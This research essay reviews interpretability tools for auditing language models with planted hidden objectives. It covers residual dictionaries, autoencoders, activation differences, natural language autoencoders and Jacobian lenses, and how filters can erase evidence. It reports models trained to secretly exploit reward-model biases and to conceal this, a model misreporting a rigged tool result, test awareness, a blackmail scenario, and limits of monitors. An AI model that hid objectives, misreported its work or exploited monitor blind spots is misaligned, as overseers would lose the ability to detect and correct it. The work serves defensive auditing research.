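For the tests, Wu and Che used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each time treating the omitted model as the new one. They planted three hidden objectives in each of these two models, one at a time, by training a small add-on to the weights. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to advocate Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, and to insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. The modified models pursued the planted objective on every audit prompt and on none of the control prompts.

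Wu and Che trained the residual dictionary on transcripts of both kinds, then sorted its latents by how much more active they were on the audit transcripts. In all six runs (three for each model, each covering all three objectives), the top latent was the one for the planted objective. For the dessert brand, its strongest examples included the brand's name. On Mistral, they ran the same ranking with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a crosscoder that compared the modified Mistral with Llama:

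| Method | Average rank of the best objective-related latent | Median activity ratio of the top six latents, audit to control | Data needed for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 12 (standard deviation 6) | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 (standard deviation 5) | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 1 (standard deviation 0) | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts |

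Both older methods captured the objective, although Wu and Che describe them as failing. The relevant latents ranked around ninth and twelfth out of about 4,000, so an auditor who read the top 20 would usually have found them, but a display cut off at the top five would usually have hidden them. The older methods' top latents separated the two kinds of transcript at least as sharply as the residual dictionary's did, so they were probably picking up another difference between the transcripts, such as desserts in general.

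The comparison also changes both the method and the training text. The residual dictionary learned from the audit transcripts, and in the dessert example 59% of its training tokens came from transcripts that displayed the objective. The older methods trained on 400 million tokens, too many to have come from a few hundred transcripts. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same 360 transcripts, without subtracting anything, would show how much of the improvement comes from the residual and how much from the choice of text.

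Using Llama as the crosscoder's second model made the planted difference harder to find, because any ordinary difference between Mistral and Llama could outrank it. An auditor who has the model from before the extra training can avoid this by using that model instead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a modified crosscoder to isolate the effects of narrow fine-tuning, and examines the three latents that look least shared between the models. In most of its tests, the top-ranked latent caused the planted behaviour. That is better than ninth place, though the two papers planted different behaviours and ranked latents differently.

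To test whether the planted models used the latents, Wu and Che pushed the activations away from the top six directions throughout each answer. The share of answers that displayed the objective fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, to 5% at 15, and to zero at 16. The control answers never displayed the objective, with or without the intervention, so they reveal little about side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and a generic answer would not mention a dessert brand either. Pushing equally hard along six random directions would help to show whether the objective disappeared because the models used those latents or because the answers became generic.

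### Relative to the panel

Subtracting what the panel predicts is also a filter. If all the models in the panel flatter their users, the atlas can represent flattery, and a new model's flattery may not appear in the residual. Wu and Che note that any mechanism the whole panel shares becomes normal. An auditor who relied on the residual would therefore find quirks of one model more easily than faults common to the industry.

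The residual also includes much that isn't specific to the new model. Even for the models used to build it, the atlas left between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained. For Qwen, the unexplained share was 53% when the model was in the panel and 73% when it was not, so most of its residual would have remained even if it had been included. Much of the rest of the atlas's shortfall may resemble the dark matter in ordinary autoencoders. Wu and Che found that massive activations were the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. As with the unexplained share in ICON, the size of the residual doesn't show what it contains.

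They also looked for behaviors that nobody had planted, using an unmodified Qwen model. Its residual dictionary contained a cluster of latents about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. On the prompts they tested, Qwen always declined to discuss certain political topics and always framed social issues in terms of public order. Pushing against the cluster lowered these rates from 100% to 64% and 42%, respectively, and hardly changed the model's responses to 100 unrelated prompts on subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

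This is the closest the study comes to a natural case, and the unrelated prompts make it more convincing than a drop in the rates alone would. But nobody knows the correct finding, and the scoring used an automated rubric. All four panel models had Western training, and Wu and Che point out that if the panel had included models closer to Qwen's background, the atlas might have absorbed the same cluster, which would then have disappeared from the residual without any change in Qwen.

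### The auditing game

The planted dessert brand is easy to recognise once it appears. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, in which the visible habits are only symptoms of the objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgment. The audited model first read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences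 and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows about these preferences and exploits them, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data identified the objective, while the team that could only converse with the model did not. Sparse autoencoders had latents that activated when the objective was relevant, even on innocuous questions. A United Nations University article adds that these latents helped the teams connect the model's odd behaviour to the training documents about reward models.

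This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the autoencoders, since the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are too few to separate the effects, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the hidden objective.

AI agents can play the auditing game any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with conversation, data search and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be lower on a new case.

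An agent can also fail to use evidence that was never filtered out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surface accurate evidence when tested alone often fail to improve an agent's results. Agents may underuse a tool, struggle to separate signal from noise in its output, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that were easier to audit. A filter that deletes some real evidence could therefore still improve an audit if it makes the agent more likely to act on the rest.

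### What the dictionary had read

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in the 2025 experiments could succeed when the sparse autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when its training text left those documents out. As with a rare trigger string, an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a latent for a concept that almost never appears in its training text, even if the concept is in the activations.

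The result also weakens the successful audits as evidence for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on incriminating documents may work as a complicated search engine for those documents. An auditor would need the documents to train the autoencoder, and could search them directly instead. They also raise a concern about objectives that a model pieces together from many documents, none of which states the objective outright. An autoencoder might have no latent for such an objective even if it were trained on all the relevant text.

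In 2026 they repeated the audit with a new agent and an autoencoder trained only on generic data. They chose a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had found latents for reward-model preferences. The agents' reports cited latents for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects these habits. Giving agents the autoencoder did not reliably raise their success rate, whether or not they could search the training data.

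The missing concept was probably present in the activations, because it appeared in the output of a tool that describes the same layer's activations in words. A filter is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failure. The generic dictionary had apparently split the objective into familiar pieces, so no ranking or threshold could have recovered a latent for the whole. Nobody seems to have searched this autoencoder's residual for the concept.

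The results also depend on the layer. When the same kind of text tool was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor who examined only that layer might have concluded that the habits were unrelated.

More data didn't always help the agents either. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than those that could search everything. Agents with access to the later training data seemed to assume the problem had started there and spent most of their searches on it. Agents without that data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

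### A latent with the wrong description

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) planted the same objective in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it not to confess. Attempts to extract a confession through conversation almost never worked.

They then took an existing autoencoder for the original Llama, which had not been trained on the planted documents. They summed each latent's activity on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and inspected the 20 most active latents. One of these was active in conversations wherever the model showed a planted habit, such as quoting a country's population, adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on mentions of the Oxford study in the planted documents. In this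 case, a generic dictionary seems to have captured something close to the idea connecting the habits.

In the original model, the same latent responds mostly to chemistry terms and other technical content, and also to text about machine learning. A tool that labelled it from those examples might call it "scientific terminology". An auditor who saw this label on a film recommendation would have good reason to think the latent was noise. A filter that kept only latents whose descriptions fit the conversation would delete it, and a filter that removed latents with several unrelated meanings might delete it too. People also often skip the marker token where the researchers found the latent.

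Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have led an auditing team to the objective. They did not report ablating the latent. A latent for technical style might also respond to populations and decimal places for ordinary reasons, but that would not explain the films or the voting. The two experiments differ in the model, the autoencoder and the training method, so we can't tell from them why a generic dictionary worked better in one than in the other.

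### Traces on unrelated text

An auditor who has the model from before the extra training can do without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), by the same lead researchers as the crosscoder study, subtracts one model's activations from the other's on ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference over 10,000 texts:

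$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right)$$

The web text is unrelated to the extra training, so the average could be meaningless. To interpret it, the researchers converted it into the tokens it most resembles, and they also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday questions. They tried both methods on 33 models with planted facts, habits or preferences, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

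One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its average difference produced the tokens "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers amplified the difference, the model brought up cats in response to a request for a joke about a barista. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the best position, depending on the model and the type of training.

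They then gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model's extra training was about. A second AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or behaviour:

| What the agent had | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
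| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Averaging hid rare cues in attribution maps, but here it exposed the planted topic. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel over 10,000 texts, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model shows on almost any input. The method should therefore work poorly on a model that behaves differently only when a rare trigger is in the input.

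Common ways of cleaning up data could remove this evidence. Researchers who worry about attention sinks often leave out the first token. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily, a sensible choice for their question. Later positions still contained information about the fine-tuning, but generally less than early ones.

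*Diff Mining* (2026) points out a weakness in the step that amplifies the difference. If the extra training makes a topic slightly more likely but still improbable, the amplification needed to bring it into an answer may make the answer incoherent. The researchers look for the strongest amplification that keeps the answers coherent, so they could miss such a topic.

### Do planted objectives leave unusually strong traces?

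The traces may be easy to read because the training was so narrow. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the fine-tuned model's shift along $\bar{\delta}$ by substituting the original model's value in that direction. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting. Gemma's predictions on unrelated text became slightly worse, but by about as much as they did with substitutions along comparison directions.

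Broader training left much weaker traces. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and training image-and-text models for a specialised domain left partial ones. The researchers also compared models from before chat training with versions given both chat training and the planted training. The agent did about as well as before, so it could still detect the small planted change alongside the much larger change from chat training. Few objectives that arise without being planted are likely to be this easy to detect.

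This supports the objection that audits of planted objectives overstate what the same tools would find in practice. The objection applies to Wu and Che's results too, since their models pursued the objective on every audit prompt. It applies somewhat less to the auditing game, where the model learned dozens of habits in several stages. But natural objectives could be easier to detect in some ways. A model that learned over months of training to score well on a flawed reward model might show this in many more situations than a model with a small add-on.

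Mixing unrelated text in with the planted documents makes the test more realistic. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents about false facts and added up to twice as many ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten planted documents made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many ordinary texts, amplifying the difference had almost no more effect on the topic than leaving it out.

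In one Llama model, the smallest amount of added text reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Learning suffered much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore retain much of what someone planted in it after the easily readable trace is gone. Training the dessert-brand models on mixed data and then rebuilding the residual dictionary would show whether the planted latent still ranks first.

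## Filtering readouts written in words

A generic dictionary failed to reveal the planted model's objective, but a tool that describes activations in English revealed it. The tool's output is much easier to read than a list of latents, but some of it is false, so the auditor has to filter it by hand, deciding which statements to ignore.

### From an activation to text and back

The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes four or five short snippets. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the snippets and tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training reduces the average squared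 error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description that the verbalizer $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text passages. They had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write these summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

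They measured success as the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still fails to convey 20% to 40% of the variance.

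Descriptions that score well on average can still leave out small cues. Suppose a trigger phrase accounts for 1% of the variation in an activation, along a direction unrelated to everything else. Mentioning the phrase could improve the reconstruction of that activation by at most one percentage point, so training only weakly rewards the verbalizer for using one of its few snippets on it.

Some information disappears before the verbalizer writes anything. The researchers scale every activation to the same length, so the text can't reflect information encoded only in the length. They mention that Gemma-3-27B has rare activations far longer than the rest. In transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, the auditor also has to choose which tokens to describe, because each description takes about 500 tokens and describing every token is impractical.

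### Reading for themes

When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a man and a carrot, the verbalizer's description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an example of a hallucination, and recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and checking findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give a specific claim more weight when it recurs at several tokens.

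To test these habits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged whether each was true. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description might correctly identify the subject but cite a chronicle the passage never mentioned.

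To measure recurrence, they described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so there is no reason to expect further training of this kind to make the filter unnecessary.

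A recurrence rule can work very well under favourable conditions. Suppose a true claim has a 50% chance of reappearing at each of the nine earlier tokens and a false one has a 10% chance. If the reappearances are independent, a reader who requires at least three would keep 91% of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones. They probably aren't independent, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake. The rule would also discard every true claim about something that happens at only one token.

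All these tests concern claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text itself. A passage's subject usually stays the same for many tokens, so true claims about it naturally recur. A step in the model's reasoning may last for only one token, and none of the tests show whether recurrence is a reliable sign that a claim about such a step is true.

### What the discarded claims contain

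To test individual claims with the reconstructor, the researchers deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which supports filtering out false claims. But deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. A description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps to locate the activation, so deleting the name may remove a useful hint about the dynasty.

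Both trends were noisy, so the deletion test is too weak to check any single claim. It also measures how much a claim contributes to the whole vector, so a filter that kept only claims with a large effect would drop the trigger phrase in the earlier example, even if the verbalizer had described it correctly.

Another test measured the effect of rewriting whole descriptions. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the exact wording does not seem to hide much information. The score fell substantially when the descriptions were rewritten for coherence, which removes contradictory claims, or shortened to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information. The reconstructor's unfamiliarity with the new wording is unlikely to explain the larger drops, since translation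 into French had little effect.

A contradiction in a readout may reflect a choice the model has not yet made. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The readouts indicated that even numbers earned a reward, but mentioned both odd and even answers without settling on either. Editing them to be consistent would remove the sign that the model had not yet chosen.

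The coherence result doesn't show how much of the lost information was about anything like a shortcut. The rewrites may also have dropped useful statements along with the contradictory ones. Restoring the removed statements one at a time would show which ones affected the reconstruction. Doing the same for a model with a planted shortcut would show whether any of them help an auditor find it.

### Claims that appear at one token

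In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's readout indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how a model's internal features influence one another and the output, supported this account.

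The descriptions also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Because nothing similar appeared at earlier tokens, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They did not use the attribution graphs to test this part of the account. A strict recurrence rule would have deleted the references to deception, while reporting them without saying where they appeared would have made the model look worse than the evidence warranted.

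The reward experiment also depended on one token, a closing angle bracket in the system prompt. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of that token, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added a multiple of the difference at the same position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Someone who skipped punctuation would have missed the token where the model most strongly encoded the reward. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

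To find out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, the same researchers use a rule that is almost the opposite of recurrence. They describe 50 random tokens from the model's response and flag the whole transcript if even one description mentions an evaluation. This rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports that it flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

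Mentions of testing are rare in descriptions of ordinary conversations, which makes an isolated mention elsewhere more credible. If the verbalizer invented such mentions independently in one description out of 1,000, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would contain at least one. The rate is below 1%, which implies fewer than about one invented mention in 5,000 descriptions. The verbalizer often invents phrases and names, but it seldom invents mentions of testing. The credibility of a single claim therefore depends on how often similar claims appear where they should not. Ordinary conversations are an imperfect comparison, however, because they contain less exam-style material that might lead the verbalizer to mention testing by mistake.

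The absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence. If one token in 1,000 encoded a suspicion, a sample of 50 tokens would miss it 95% of the time. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader who read only what the model had written. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention it.

### "Russian" before "vodka"

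The most instructive case for filtering is an unplanted fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian and suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, where nothing in the text plausibly explained them.

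An auditor could easily have dismissed these references as invention, since the verbalizer often invents details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then searched the descriptions for language names in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently and well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Languages invented at random would not have matched the replies so consistently.

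The pattern suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for training but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples like this. Retraining without them would test this explanation more strongly, but the hypothesis had predicted an unusual defect in the data before anyone found it.

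The recurrence rule would have kept this evidence because the references were persistent, but checking the descriptions against the prompt could have removed it. Anthropic recommends that check for catching factual hallucinations, and it works well for an invented white jacket. However, "the user is Russian" could be false or unsupported as a statement about the conversation and still accurately describe what the model represented. A shortcut often leads a model to a conclusion that the input does not justify, so a correct description of that conclusion is likely to fail that check.

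This is one success, from transcripts in which the model had already gone wrong. Applying the same search to conversations where the model replied normally would show how often the descriptions name a language without the model switching to it. The example also doesn't show that the rule would keep a weaker signal. If the model had represented Russian at only one token before switching language, that evidence would have looked like the white jacket.

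### What the descriptions added to an audit

The audit of the model that secretly exploits reward-model preferences is a test with a known answer. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the root cause in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, an agent got the model to display a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of tokens throughout the reply. Some descriptions linked the habit to known biases of reward models. These references appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where a strict rule about neighbouring tokens might discard them. But they recurred across conversations, including some that began with general questions about the model's goals. Comparing the same position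 in many conversations could therefore preserve a signal that comparing nearby tokens would miss.

The NLA mainly helped agents recognise what the habits had in common, and did not help them find many more individual habits. It also raised the success rate when agents had access to all the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the early training text, where they found the planted documents quickly anyway.

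In the comparison with sparse autoencoders, neither tool was trained on the planted documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on them. Its output might therefore reflect information stored in its own weights as well as the activation it was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA bringing out the audited model's knowledge. Either source would help an auditor discover the objective. To find out what the activations contributed, someone could give the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model without the planted objective and count how often it still mentioned reward models.

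The researchers also changed the grading after finding that an earlier grader gave too little credit to reports that established the objective from the model's internals. They added a rule to credit such evidence, adjusted the rubric until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports, and then applied it unchanged to every run. The new rule seems reasonable, since the tool is meant to provide this kind of evidence, but it makes comparisons with earlier win rates unreliable, as do the changes to the agent and its software.

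The choice of layer affected whether reward models appeared in an NLA's output at all, and it also mattered in the poem experiment. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing an activation with one rebuilt from edited text changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but adding the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited text succeeded about half the time.

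### Identifying a state without explaining it

These results don't settle what a good reconstruction proves about the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that it proves the text is sufficient to rebuild the activation, not that the text is true. Their example is a description with two parts: a correct statement that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a further claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

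If the words alone are enough to identify the activation, the second part could be true, false or missing without changing the score. For example, the verbalizer could replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would stay the same. If the new wording did change the reconstruction, the score would depend on how close the reconstruction came to the original vector, not on whether the claim was true. Intervening on the state and observing the model's behaviour could distinguish these explanations, but the reconstructor doesn't do this.

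Any filter that relies on reconstruction would also tend to keep words that identify an activation, and might discard the statement about the activation's purpose, which is what an auditor most wants to know. It could discard a correct account of a hidden objective as readily as an invented one.

Šekrst and Geld read the deletion results the same way. Related false claims contribute more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures proximity, and true claims may contribute most only because they tend to be closest. They add that if the loss rewarded truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, and they did not. This is a good argument against treating the loss as a test of truth, though it might reward truth too weakly for the effect to show up in noisy data.

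Experiments that edit the text are harder to dismiss, because they change the model's behaviour. Changing "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers, although neither word names a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the state affects the choice, but argue that the state need not be a belief about rewards and could instead represent an instruction or a disposition towards a certain output. They raise the same doubt about test awareness, since a state that tracked how artificial prompts look would also change when researchers made the prompts more realistic.

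How much this doubt matters to an auditor looking for shortcuts depends on the claim. If a model behaves differently whenever a prompt looks artificial, that is a problem whether or not anyone calls the relevant state a belief. A claim that the model intends to deceive needs stronger evidence, because reacting to an error would call for a different response than planning to hide it.

Their most practical objection is that the advice to read for themes and then verify is least useful where the stakes are highest. Researchers can verify claims about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or inspecting its training data, but they may have no independent record of the truth about a hidden objective in a real model. The language-switching case is a partial answer. Nobody knew the cause beforehand, but the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check in the training data.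 They could not do the same for a hidden objective with no identifiable source in that data.

### Lists of words from the Jacobian lens

Some newer tools give single words where an NLA gives sentences, and they apply their filters in software. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. An open replication called *jspace-lenses* writes the method as

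$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over many positions and prompts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates the activation's typical effect on the final layer. After a rescaling step, the model's output matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the auditor reads the tokens with the highest scores.

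The averaging already filters out a good deal by keeping effects that are similar across contexts, much as SmoothGrad keeps a response that is similar across noisy copies of an image. If a concept affects the output one way on ordinary prompts and another way after a rare trigger, the average will mostly reflect the ordinary effect. The lens is also limited to single tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the space spanned by combinations of the lens's directions is only hoped to approximate the model's internal "cognitive space".

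In practice, some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, deals with this by sorting the activations at each layer into clusters and computing a separate matrix $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$. It then combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\,J_{\ell,c}$$

The weights mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. A later step removes spurious tokens from the list the auditor sees.

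Discarding a cluster may do little harm. The lens still produces a readout for activations in that cluster, using a matrix based on the other clusters. If the cluster contained one position in 1,000, it would have supplied only 0.1% of the weight in the original average, so the J-lens would hardly have reflected it either. But a poor readout may come from noisy gradients or from the model doing something unusual in that cluster. In the second case, the replacement matrix might produce a sensible list of words that misrepresents the computation.

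The token filter could remove evidence more directly, because the reader never sees the tokens it removes. A hidden behaviour triggered by an odd string could produce odd tokens, which might look spurious to someone who does not know about the trigger. But filtering could also expose evidence, because a few meaningless tokens that appear everywhere could push a useful word off the visible part of the list.

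Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that, across their evaluations, the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses. For example, "Texas" is an intermediate step when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. This is evidence that the filters help recover concepts that researchers already expect. Their short update reports no test of what the discarded clusters or tokens contained and leaves the detailed experiments to a longer post. A test with a planted trigger would need to compare the word lists before and after each filter, because the average score on expected concepts could improve even if a filter removed an unexpected one.

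Part of the improvement comes from a method that the J++ lens takes from *R-lens* and that deletes nothing. It replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind the maps that exposed the horse tag. *R-lens* reports far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens never shows. Its directions for intermediate steps also had stronger causal effects in ablation tests. Some of the incoherent output evidently came from how the J-lens measured the model.

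Unfiltered word lists can mislead. *J-Lens*, an account of a failed replication on GPT-2, compared the J-lens with the logit lens, which skips the Jacobian and converts an intermediate activation straight into token scores. On one measure, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer and outside the top ten until the last. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made essentially no difference. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the failure may not apply to larger ones, but an auditor who took every word on those lists seriously would have wasted a lot of time.

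### Use in monitoring

An auditor can return to a description that she first dismissed, but an automatic monitor has to decide immediately whether to raise an alarm. Anthropic has begun to use such tools as automatic monitors. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

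Lindsey reports that tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Better thresholds could reduce some errors, such as alarms over invented details, but could not help with information that the tools are unable to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

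## How tools should handle outliers

A filter is safer if people can undo it and somebody has measured what it removes. The experiments so far suggest six steps for a tool's makers and users, but nobody has tested the whole procedure. The order of the steps and the rule for deciding what to read are inferences.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keep the raw output and let people switch the filter off | A tool from 2026 does part of this, but nobody has compared audits with and without it |
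| Record why the tool set each item aside | Three experts tried it on 16,384 latents |
| Report the share that the tool leaves unexplained | Tested with planted cues and objectives |
| Repeat the measurement, then ablate against a control of the same size | Well tested as separate checks, but not for sorting a filter's discards |
| Run planted shortcuts through the filter | Untested as a way to measure an erasure rate |
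| Review a random sample of the discards | Untested, though the statistics are standard |

### Keep the raw output and record the reason

The software in the knee example deleted bright spots before drawing the map. It could instead save the original map and hide the spots only on screen, so that one click would bring the tag back. The display should also show how many spots are hidden, so that engineers know a filter is on and have a reason to switch it off.

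The main drawback of saving full activations is the storage they need. An activation vector of 3,584 numbers takes about 7 kilobytes, so a million tokens take about 7 gigabytes for one layer. Saving only the active latents takes far less space but loses the residual. Tools can also save space by storing the inputs, settings, random seeds and model version and recomputing the rest on demand, but this works only while the auditor still has access to the model.

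Guidance for evaluating models already recommends keeping similar records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs as well as averages, read anomalous outputs, and record which settings they discarded and why. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The document covers tests of what models can do and does not mention interpretability tools, but an outsider checking a filter would need the same information.

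People can't switch off every filter afterwards. For example, if training has repurposed a rare latent, no display setting will restore it. In such cases the tool can store the unfiltered version, such as the plain gradient map alongside the SmoothGrad map, or a list of what the filter removed, such as the tokens removed by the J++ lens.

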